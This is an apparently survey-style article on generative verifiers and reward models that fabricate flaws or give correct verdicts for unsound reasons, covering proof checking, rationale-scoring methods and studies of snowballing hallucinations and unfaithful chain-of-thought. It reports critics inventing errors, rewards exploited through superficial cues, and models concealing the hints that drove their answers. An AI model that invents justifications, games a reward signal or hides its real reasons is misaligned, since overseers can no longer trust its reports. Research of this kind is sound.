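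*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) proposes a way to train models to meet written requirements and uses the same three-part reward. Ball reports that verifiers hallucinate issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% of the time with it. He gives these figures twice but never says who counted the false issues, which critiques were checked, or how many. None of the paper's experiments compares training with and without meta-verification. Until someone documents the measurement, the drop from 19% to 4% is not evidence that meta-verification works.

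There is some indirect evidence from the model that DeepSeek trained with the verifier. The verifier served as a generative reward model, meaning a critic that writes a rationale before its verdict and whose verdict is the reward for training another model. The model in training had to write a proof and then a critique of its own proof. Its reward, provided that the format was right, was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × rating of its critique).

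If the proof deserves a score of 0, claiming that it is correct earns nothing. Admitting the failure earns 0.24 if the named flaw is real and nothing if it is invented.

Mathematicians graded the resulting model's best proofs. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real issues in its proof. These results would be very unlikely if the verifier had regularly given wrong scores, but they could still have occurred if it gave some false reasons for correct scores, because the scores determined most of the reward.

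### Labels without mathematicians

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. DeepSeek automated the labelling of new proofs in four steps:

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof.
2. Each critique that reports a flaw goes through several meta-verification checks, and counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
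4. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the label is 1. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a figure.

A fabricated detail can do more damage here than in the original training. If most of the checks confirm an invented flaw in a sound proof, that proof may enter the training data as flawed. The next verifier is then rewarded for finding fault with it, which extends the loophole to sound proofs.

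The majority vote guards against occasional mistakes. If each check had a 20% chance of wrongly confirming an invented flaw, and the checks were independent, a majority of five would confirm it only about 6% of the time. But repeated checks by one model are not independent, because a false flaw that looks plausible to the model once will probably look plausible again.

### Whether a named flaw is easier to check

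DeepSeek's procedure relies on the idea that checking a named flaw is easier than finding one. A critic has to search the whole proof to find a flaw, whereas a checker can go straight to the step in question.

Nie, Ye and colleagues tested this idea in October 2026 in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On research-level problems, the model judged either whether a whole proof was valid or whether one named error was real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. It scored 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for named errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two tasks did not use the same items, so part of the gap may come from supposed errors that were easy to dismiss.

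Nie and colleagues built a verifier on this principle. It searches for errors in the whole proof and then in successively smaller parts. A validator classifies each supposed error as not real, minor or substantial, and the verifier rejects the proof if any error is substantial. The table shows how many invalid proofs the verifier rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones. It compares the verifier with a vote among 16 judgements of the whole proof.

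| Collection of proofs | Vote on whole proofs | Named errors, untrained checker | Named errors, trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad level) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The researchers chose the rejection cut-off using the same proofs they report results on, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for all three methods. The gains reflect a more thorough search for errors as well as easier checking. Still, the advantage is large on all three collections, which supports DeepSeek's assumption.

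In the same experiments, when Nie and colleagues allowed no valid Putnam proof to be rejected, the untrained checker rejected none of the invalid ones. This implies that at least one valid proof had received a false or trivial objection that the checker endorsed as firmly as any real error. A majority vote like DeepSeek's would have accepted that objection. Training the checker on examples of substantial and insubstantial errors raised the share of invalid proofs rejected under this rule from 0% to 85.8%.

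Checking also takes a lot of computation. On the 200 Hard2Verify proofs, the search produced 672 supposed errors, and judging each of them 16 times took about half of the system's total.

Recchia and colleagues' checkers did poorly when a right verdict was supported by bad reasons, but they had to work out what was wrong with an argument. A meta-verifier starts with a claim about a particular step, and the more specific the critique is, the easier its task. A vague complaint such as "the argument lacks rigour" gives it little to check.

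### Comparing critiques with expert annotations

A checker that knows where the real errors are has a much easier task. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (July 2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues had mathematicians annotate 888 proofs written by models. The mathematicians marked and explained the first fatal error in each proof and any minor errors before it.

One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 9 makes a fatal error by assuming that a shortest curve exists. Step 5 has a harmless slip in a sign convention. A critic that rejects the proof because of step 5 reaches the right verdict but misses the fatal error.

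A model compares each critique with the annotations. It counts a reported error as a match only if the critique points to the same step for essentially the same reason, and if the text of the proof supports the claim. Its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. The critique then receives one of four scores:

- 1 for a full match;
- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing minor ones or adding limited false ones;
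- 0.5 for the right verdict with badly matched reasons;
- 0 for the wrong verdict.

Kong and colleagues tested eleven models, four of which appear below.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0 |

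The eleven models' scores on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 points when their reasons were also graded. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons usually matched the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly twice as many but lost far more points when its reasons were graded.

These losses don't show how often the models invent flaws, because a right verdict with entirely false reasons still receives 0.5, and a critique can also lose credit by missing a minor error. Given GPT-5.5's loss of 18 points, anywhere from almost none to about half of its correct rejections could have badly matched critiques.

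In the benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected valid proofs 95 times. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these mistakes to excessive strictness, where the model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as serious errors. Most of its false alarms were therefore closer to exaggerated minor complaints than to invented flaws.

Kong and colleagues also trained two versions of their own verifier, one rewarded for the verdict alone and the other rewarded with the four-level score. They tested both on 94 other proofs and scored only the verdicts. The version rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The test set is small, but this comparison avoids the weakness in DeepSeek's because it used agreement with expert verdicts, rather than with the ratings used in training,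 as the measure. The result also suggests that rewarding true reasons can improve verdicts, which DeepSeek did not see.

The method needs expert annotations for every proof, so it can't check critiques of new work.

### Reviewing the bug report

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, prompted existing models, without extra training, to write a proof and then repeatedly check it for errors and revise it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this procedure solved five of the six IMO problems. When each model instead picked the best of 32 attempts, it scored between 21.4% and 38.1%.

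The critic in this procedure writes a bug report that labels each issue as a critical error or a gap in the justification, and quotes the passage where it occurs. Anyone can confirm with a text search that the quotation is real. This rules out complaints about passages that don't exist, but the critic can still quote a correct step and invent a flaw in it.

Two further stages deal with false claims of error. An optional review of the bug report deletes issues that are not real. The model that wrote the proof then considers each remaining issue, and if it disagrees with one, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. Huang and Yang compare this to an author responding to a mistaken referee. An invented flaw therefore usually leads to some unnecessary rewriting, but it doesn't become a training label.

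Huang and Yang had the impression that their critic seldom missed critical errors, and that the errors it reported as critical were not always critical but almost always called for some revision. It also flagged gaps that no mathematician would consider gaps. Huang and Yang did not measure how often the critic was wrong or how much the review helped.

A proof has to pass five checks in a row before the procedure accepts it. This protects against missed errors, but it also means that a single invented flaw can stop a sound proof from passing. DeepSeek's most intensive search was stricter, and counted a proof as finished early only if it passed 64 checks. If a critic invented a flaw in 2% of its critiques of a sound proof, independently each time, the proof would pass five checks 90% of the time but 64 checks only 27% of the time.

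### Testing the repair

A critique can also include a correction, which a checker can test too. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a correct reference solution to each mathematics problem and had it critique another solution. The model went through the steps, named the first error and wrote a corrected solution. The same model then checked the corrected solution without seeing the reference. The team discarded the critique if the model found any error, and trained the model on the critiques that passed.

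Of 665,000 attempts, 51.4% passed. The pass rate ranged from 91.8% for school-level word problems to 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the training data contained relatively few critiques of work on the hardest problems.

The filter targeted critiques that approved every step of a solution and then abruptly declared the final answer wrong because it differed from the one in the correct solution. The model had the right verdict but had not found the error, much like the uncertain verifier in DeepSeek's case. Removing the filter lowered the trained critic's score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2, and its score for correcting them from 56.8 to 56.0.

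This test checks whether the repaired solution is valid, but not whether the criticism was correct. A critic could therefore pass by objecting to a correct step and then using the solution it had seen to write a valid one. This weakness may partly explain the filter's modest effect.

Tang and colleagues also had the model plant errors in correct solutions, as OpenAI's contractors had done with code. The planted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips and confused variables, and critics trained on them got worse at correcting solutions as the training data grew.

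### Checking a proof in pieces

A critic can invent a flaw because it loses track of a long argument, for example by overlooking an assumption stated several pages earlier. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) divides proofs into short blocks to reduce this risk. A model rewrites the proof so that each block contains its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each block separately, and a final step selects the reported errors that matter.

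The team counted false errors per proof, which few other studies do. With GPT-5.4 mini, the method reported fewer false errors than a direct reading of the whole proof, both on olympiad problems and on 100 research papers with 109 known errors. The count for the research papers is an upper limit because the annotations include only errors the papers' authors had disclosed, so some of the "false" errors could be real ones nobody had noticed.

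However, if the model changes the meaning of a step while rewriting it, the checker may find a real flaw that the original does not have. A critique based on that flaw would contain a fabricated detail even though the checker reasoned correctly. Barkallah and colleagues added an optional stage that compares the rewrite with the original and repairs any differences.

They also ran the whole procedure up to eight times and treated a step as wrong if any run flagged it. Because each additional run can only add flags, recall tended to rise and precision tended to fall. OpenAI had found the same trade-off with longer critiques.

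### Errors in research papers

By late 2026, critics were finding real errors in research mathematics. Nie and colleagues applied their system, now with stronger models, to 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its field. The system reported significant mistakes in all 11, and mathematicians confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after corrections. The system found a mistake in a draft paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. People and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed it.

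These results show that the system can find errors that matter to specialists. Nie and colleagues don't say how many of the other errors it reported in these papers were false, so its precision on research papers is unknown.

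## Reward models that pick the right answer for bad reasons

Most generative reward models read a request and two answers, write a rationale and pick the better answer. This task is less clear-cut than checking a proof, where a mathematician can settle whether a reported flaw exists, because the request may be for an advertisement or some comforting words. A model that guesses will pick the right answer half the time, and training that scores only the verdict rewards these lucky guesses. DeepSeek tried to fix the same problem in its proof verifier.

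Five studies from 2026 examined the reasons behind such choices. All five used HelpSteer3, a public collection of paired answers in which human reviewers marked the better answer and explained their choice.

### Counting the human reasons that a critic finds

RationaleRM, a project of the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, scores a critic by how many of the reviewers' reasons it finds. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe the procedure:

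1. GPT-5 splits the reviewers' comments on a pair of answers into single, specific points and drops vague remarks such as "this answer is better".
2. The critic lists its five most important reasons and picks an answer.
3. Another model matches the critic's reasons with the human points and gives each match a score from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad remark can't count several times.
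4. The sum of the scores, divided by the number of human points, is the critic's result for that pair.

Wang and colleagues call the average over all pairs "rationale consistency", which is a form of recall. Their main test set has 1,000 pairs, each with three to seven human points.

In one pair, the user asks for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four ads with hashtags, and Answer B offers three short slogans. The reviewers preferred B and made four points. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B, but gave different reasons.

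| Human point | Found by o3-mini | Found by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, Tips | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad | No | No |
| A goes over 100 characters | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |

Both models get full marks for the verdict, but o3-mini scores 0 out of 4 for its reasons and o3 scores 3 out of 4. o3-mini's reasons included that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji, and separates its options more clearly. It accepted B's label and did not check the length of A's ads, the first of which has 119 characters with its hashtags. But these remarks describe the answers' presentation more or less accurately, so the score of zero doesn't mean that o3-mini invented anything.

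The best of 19 models found only about 40% of the points that human reviewers raised. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdict accuracy was similar. A critic can also be marked down for giving a good reason that none of the reviewers mentioned.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean giving the right label for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term normally refers to scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal. The experiments compare lists of reasons and don't test whether o3-mini had any goal or intended to mislead anyone.

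### Verdict-only training makes reasons vaguer

The Qwen team also trained two critics from the same starting model. One received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. For the other, the team multiplied this reward by a score for its reasons, much as DeepSeek had done.

The score for the reasons is average precision, a standard measure. For each reason that matches a human point, it takes the share of matches among the reasons up to and including that one. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the critic lists five reasons. If its first, second and fourth reasons match, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth match, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36. An invented reason at the top of the list therefore lowers the score a lot, but one that comes after the last match doesn't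 lower it at all.

| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Verdict-only training made the reasons worse on both test sets, even though the two critics received nearly identical rewards for their verdicts throughout. Wang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, label the faults in each reason. After verdict-only training, 62% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. Remarks about style and uncheckable claims also became more common. With the combined reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared.

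The main effect in these figures is vagueness. None of the seven fault labels covers a false statement about an answer, so the figures can't show whether verdict-only training led to more fabricated details. It could have led to fewer, because "Response B is more detailed" gives a critic less opportunity to be wrong than a claim about a particular line.

One of the paper's examples does contain a plain falsehood. A user asks how to stop futurize, a tool for updating old Python code, from adding certain imports. Answer A recommends a setting that the human reviewers considered wrong or non-existent. After verdict-only training, the critic praised answer A and said it used the correct setting. But the model had already called this setting correct before any training, so verdict-only training did not introduce the error. The critic trained with the combined reward objected to the settings in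 both answers.

### Correct verdicts that fail a check

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a yes-or-no test instead of a count. A checker model reads a reference rationale, works out which reasons were decisive, and decides whether the critic's rationale contains them. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, defines spurious correctness as

(correct verdicts whose rationale fails the check) / (all correct verdicts).

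They compared two critics, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that looked almost equally good by verdict accuracy. Scaled to 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, their results are:

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 747 | 741 |
| Correct verdicts whose rationale failed | 441 | 296 |
| Spurious correctness | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct verdicts whose rationale passed | 306 | 445 |

The gap was about as large or larger on the team's two other test sets. On PPE-Preference, for example, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same verdict accuracy (65.1% and 65.2%), but their spurious correctness was 62.4% and 36.9%, respectively.

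The checker has to mark a rationale "incorrect" whether it misses the decisive reason, is too vague, or invents a reason. In the paper's example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The critic prefers the right reply but cites its bulleted list as the reason, whereas the reference cites its empathy. The reply does have a bulleted list, so the rationale fails even though it contains no false statement.

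The measured rate also depends heavily on the choice of references and pass mark. Lai and colleagues put the spurious correctness of Gemini-2.5-Pro on HelpSteer3 at 12.4%. A different group at Alibaba compared the same model's rationales with the reviewers' comments on HelpSteer3 and found flaws behind 26.1% of its correct verdicts (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*).

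In the R-Align measurements, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales, checked other models' rationales against them, and was itself one of the critics tested. It scored best, with a spurious correctness of 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and below 2% on the other two sets. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the references by combining human reviewers' comments. The other two sets contain only labels, so it had to justify each label it was given, even if the label was wrong. The scores below 2% on those sets mostly show that Gemini-3-Pro's rationales agree with references it wrote itself.

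To check some of Gemini-3-Pro's decisions, people assessed 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales. Gemini-3-Pro's decisions agreed well with theirs, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. This reasonably supports the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, but it provides little evidence of how Gemini-3-Pro treats its own rationales.

Reasoning before the verdict did not always reduce spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 had a spurious correctness of 11.7% in its reasoning version and 20.5% in its chat version, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had 29.5% in its reasoning version and 24.9% in its chat version.

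### How a bad reason could damage training

Lai and colleagues then used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B to train copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. For each request, the critic compared the smaller model's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The smaller model received a reward of +1 if the critic preferred its answer and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length.

The reward rose steadily in both runs. The smaller model also kept improving on tests of science, programming, instruction following and general conversation when Qwen3-14B was the critic, but its average score on these tests collapsed when the critic was RRM-32B.

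The rationale can affect this reward only through the verdicts. Suppose a critic always picks the answer with a bulleted list, and in a test set that answer is the better one in 75 out of 100 pairs. The critic's verdict accuracy is 75%, about as good as the critics above. A model trained on its verdicts will learn to put a list in every answer, and those answers will win comparisons regardless of their content. Lists will then no longer indicate a better answer, so training will have removed the correlation that produced the critic's accuracy.

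A critic with this habit might openly credit the list, as in the illustration about the presentation, or it might invent a factual error in the other answer. Either would do the same damage to training, but a person reading the critiques would have more trouble spotting the cause if the critic invented an error.

### Whether the evidence shows cause

Lai and colleagues write that high rates of spurious correctness "directly drive policy degeneration", where "policy" means the model in training. Comparing two critics can't establish that, because they differ in other ways that could have caused the collapse. RRM-32B is more than twice as large as Qwen3-14B and was trained specifically as a reward model, whereas Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model.

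The team's other experiments are better controlled. They trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B as critics, once rewarding any correct verdict and once rewarding a correct verdict only if the rationale also passed the check. During training, an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the rationales because Gemini-3-Pro was too expensive. They then used each critic to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, which had an average test score of 53.9 at the start.

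| Critic | Verdict accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Average score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and rationale | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
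| Qwen3-8B, verdict and rationale | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |

Training the larger critic only on verdicts raised its accuracy by 1.4 points and its spurious correctness by 6.9 points. The next model's score rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4, though it should have fallen if bad reasons directly damaged that model. The gain in accuracy may have offset the worse reasons. The larger critic trained on rationales produced a better model, but its verdicts were also more accurate, so better reasons may not explain the improvement.

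The strongest evidence comes from the smaller critic. Its verdict-only version and its version with rationale training started from the same model, and their verdict accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of the three test sets. Their spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 differed by 10 points, and the models they trained differed by 2.1 points on average. This is close to a comparison in which only the reasons change, but it is a single comparison, and the better-reasoned critic's advantage was uneven. On a test of instruction following, the model trained with that critic scored 26.9, below the other model's 30.3 and its own starting score of 32.0.

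Lai and colleagues also report that, across the critics they used for training, the share of HelpSteer3 pairs with both a right verdict and a passing rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with the average score of the resulting model. For verdict accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.366. Much of this contrast depends on RRM-32B. Recalculating from the six critics in the table, without RRM-32B, gives about 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for verdict accuracy, a difference too small to mean much with only six critics.

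Three other teams' experiments point mostly in the same direction:

- In the RationaleRM project, a model that trained with the verdict-only critic scored 62.0 on creative writing, and one that trained with the combined reward scored 69.1. Both had started from 41.1. On a set of hard prompts the scores were 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping margins of error.
- Wang, Wang and colleagues trained critics with and without a reward for agreeing with human comments, then used each critic to train another model. Four judge models compared the results, and the model from the comment-trained critic won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%.
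- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, re-ran RationaleRM's method with a different critic. The model it produced scored 18.9 on a test of difficult requests, no better than the 19.2 from verdict-only training. Their own way of rewarding critiques reached 21.4.

The exception may be due to the amount of training data. RationaleRM needs human comments for every training example, so Li and colleagues could use it on only 12,000 of their 60,000 examples, whereas verdict-only training used them all. Roughly matching verdict-only training with a fifth of the data is a respectable result, but a developer with many labels and few comments may gain nothing from rewarding the reasons.

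Rewarding good reasons therefore seems to produce critics that are more useful for training. The experiments provide much less evidence about fabricated details specifically, because all of these rewards also discourage reasons that are true but irrelevant.

### Checking a rationale without a reference

References are expensive if people write them and questionable if a model does. DeCert, short for decision-certificate supervision, does without them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, treat a rationale as an argument for a verdict and score it in three ways:

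- Soundness measures whether its claims are true and its conclusions follow from them.
- Coverage measures whether it deals with the important differences between the answers, which a model lists beforehand without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support measures whether its conclusions favour the verdict it gives.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third.

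To score soundness, DeCert turns the rationale into a graph that links each conclusion to the claims it rests on. A checker gives every claim a score *g* for whether the evidence supports it and a score *l* for whether it follows from its premises. The claim's own score is *g* × *l*. If any claim in the chain beneath it scores lower, DeCert reduces its score to the lowest score in that chain.

One of the paper's test questions asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B starts from the right speed of light, but when it converts metres per second to metres per hour, it divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying. It ends up with about five minutes. Suppose a critic prefers A and makes the three claims below. (The claims and scores are invented.)

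| Claim | *g* | *l* | Own score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer A divides the distance by the speed of light. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Answer B starts from the wrong speed of light. | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3. So answer A's calculation is more accurate. | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The second claim is a fabricated detail. The third claim and the verdict are both true, but the third claim's score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 because it rests partly on the second. A simple average of the three claims' individual scores would have been 0.67, which would make the rationale look mostly sound.

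DeCert takes the lowest final score for each criterion and combines these scores, weighting each criterion by its importance. In science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40. If a false claim about correctness scores 0.1 and the rationale is perfectly sound on everything else, the rationale's total soundness is 0.1 to the power of 0.40, or about 0.40. If the false claim were about clarity, which has a weight of 0.15, the total would be about 0.71.

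This rule is deliberately severe. The critique of the averaging function would get a low soundness score because it invented a faulty division, even though its objection about the skipped score was decisive. That seems too harsh for a reader who wants to know whether the function is broken, but it makes sense for training a critic not to invent things.

Sun and colleagues collected eight judgements of each pair of answers from two models. When all eight had the right verdict, training on verdicts alone could not have ranked them. DeCert took the rationales with the highest and lowest overall scores and, if the gap was large enough, trained the critic to prefer the higher-scoring one. About 3,000 of its 8,000 training comparisons came from these cases.

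In one such case, on the question about light, both rationales supported answer A. One correctly identified the conversion error and had a soundness score of 0.94. The other described B's "about 5 minutes" as factually correct, supported A largely for its presentation, and had a score of 0.23.

### Unsupported claims and false ones

After DeCert training, the share of reasons that called an answer correct without citing any evidence fell from 35.0% to 25.1%, and the share whose conclusion did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The first group, counted as "unsupported," consists of vague reasons, such as "Answer A is more accurate" with no further explanation. Such a reason may well be true, so these figures don't measure fabrication.

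A different experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring fabricated detail. Sun and colleagues took 1,000 pairs and edited one answer in each so that an important issue changed, for example by correcting an error. They counted how often the critic repeated a claim that the edit had made false. DeCert training reduced this rate from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen3-8B. A complaint about an error that is no longer there is a fabricated detail, but the test covers only this way of producing one. It doesn't measure how often critics invent flaws that were never in either version.

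The team also tested the scoring method by replacing true observations in 2,000 judgements with invented ones while keeping the verdicts. The soundness score fell noticeably in 90.5% of cases. Coverage fell in 24.0% and decision support in 19.5%, so checking only whether the reasons fit the verdict would have missed most of the inventions. The overall score fell in 89.5% of cases, but it also fell in about a fifth of cases when the researchers only added true, irrelevant details. Fabrications that a critic produces by itself may be harder to detect than these, just as natural bugs differ from planted ones.

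DeCert depends on a checker that has no human comments to consult. In a test by Wang, Wang and colleagues on 49 critiques, Gemini-2.5-Pro judged 73% correctly by itself and 92% when it could compare their main points with a human reviewer's. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. DeCert's checker judges single claims rather than whole critiques, which should make the task easier, as naming the error did in Nie and colleagues' experiments on proofs.

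The list of important issues is a weaker part of the method. Sun and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini to write these lists, and it found only 29% of the issues that human annotators had identified. The far more expensive GPT-4o found 30%.

### What the scores count

A rationale can contain a true but superficial reason, or a false detail alongside the decisive reason. The measures treat these cases very differently.

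| Measure | True but superficial reason | False detail alongside the decisive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | No effect | No effect |
| Rationale consistency (RationaleRM) | Earns nothing | Usually costs nothing |
| Spurious correctness (R-Align) | Counts as a failure | Counts as a failure if the checker notices it |
| Soundness (DeCert) | No penalty | Heavy penalty if the checker notices it |

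The 59.0% for RRM-32B and the 60% of human points that the best critics missed in the RationaleRM tests both include reasons that were shallow but not fabricated, so neither figure is a fabrication rate. A critic can also get a perfect RationaleRM score if it finds every human point and makes up one more.

EnGRICH, the method of Li and colleagues, separates omissions from errors. A model that has learned from human critiques lists the key points for a pair of answers, and a checker marks each one as correctly covered (*m* points), missing (*u* points) or misstated (*e* points). The critic's score is

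2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

A critic that covers two of four key points and omits the others gets 4/6, or 0.67. If it misstates the other two, it gets 4/8, or 0.50, so omitting a point scores higher than misstating it. In Li and colleagues' tests, removing this score from the reward increased the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. The formula still doesn't penalize false claims about anything that isn't on the list of key points.

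## Explanations written to fit a wrong verdict or a false label

A critic's reasons for a verdict can misstate the work, which means they contain a fabricated detail. They can also be true but have played no part in the verdict, and researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. Suppose a critic sees the averaging function with the note "written by a beginner". It calls the function flawed because of the note, then gives the skipped score as its reason. That reason is true and enough to justify the verdict, but the critic would also have rejected a sound function with the same note.

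The two failures need different tests. Researchers can find a fabricated detail by comparing the rationale with the work. To find an unfaithful reason, they have to keep the work the same, change something else, such as the note, and see whether the verdict changes.

### False claims in defence of a first answer

The idea that a model invents support for an answer it has already given comes from research on question answering. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 said no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

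They call it snowballing when an early mistake leads a model to make further false claims that it can identify as false when given them alone. They explain that a model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what is already there. GPT-4 began 96% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT 98%. Answering the questions takes more steps than the models can complete before the first word. That word is therefore often wrong, but it stays in the text, and an explanation that agrees with it is the most natural continuation.

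The experiment used three sets of 500 questions. All the questions in a set had the same right answer, so a wrong answer needed a specific false claim to support it, such as one about a factor, a senator or a flight. The researchers extracted this claim and asked the same model about it in a new session.

| Question | Right answer | GPT-4 answered wrongly | False claims GPT-4 then recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
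| Is this number prime? | Yes | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | No | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Do these flights connect these two cities? | No | 88.4% | 94.3% |

On average across the three sets, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added a third model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, which identified 94%.

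If a model does not recognise its own claim as false, the claim may reflect an ordinary gap in knowledge. GPT-4 said that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College, which he had not, and repeated the error when asked separately. ChatGPT recognised only 37% of its false factors as wrong, so snowballing may explain only a minority of its errors about primes.

The test with primes also has a weakness, because none of the proposed factors was correct, so a model that denied every factor would seem to recognise every false claim. The senator questions are more convincing because GPT-4 confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire but denied its earlier claim that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania.

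Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut GPT-4's error rate from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. But 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors included a claim that the model could identify as false. A false step early in the reasoning had much the same effect as a false answer given at the start.

This experiment can detect fabricated details because anyone can check a claimed factor or flight. It also gives some evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, because the answers came before them.

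A critic that must give its verdict first is in the same position as these models. Giving the verdict first generally worked best in Zhang, Li and colleagues' training experiments, but the critic can then fit its reasons to a wrong verdict.

### Hidden cues and longer reasoning

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues for their answers but left them out of their step-by-step reasoning and gave other justifications, according to the summary by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

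Unfaithful reasoning can also produce false claims. According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), models that answer a question wrongly and then explain their answer tend to reason incorrectly, even when they could have reasoned correctly by explaining first.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models given no planted cue. The researchers tested 15 leading models on pairs of opposite questions, and models sometimes answered "No" to both, changing their arguments to justify each answer. The researchers consider it less likely that the change in wording led the models to retrieve different facts, because the biases were systematic and the models sometimes kept the same facts for one version of a question but altered them for the other.

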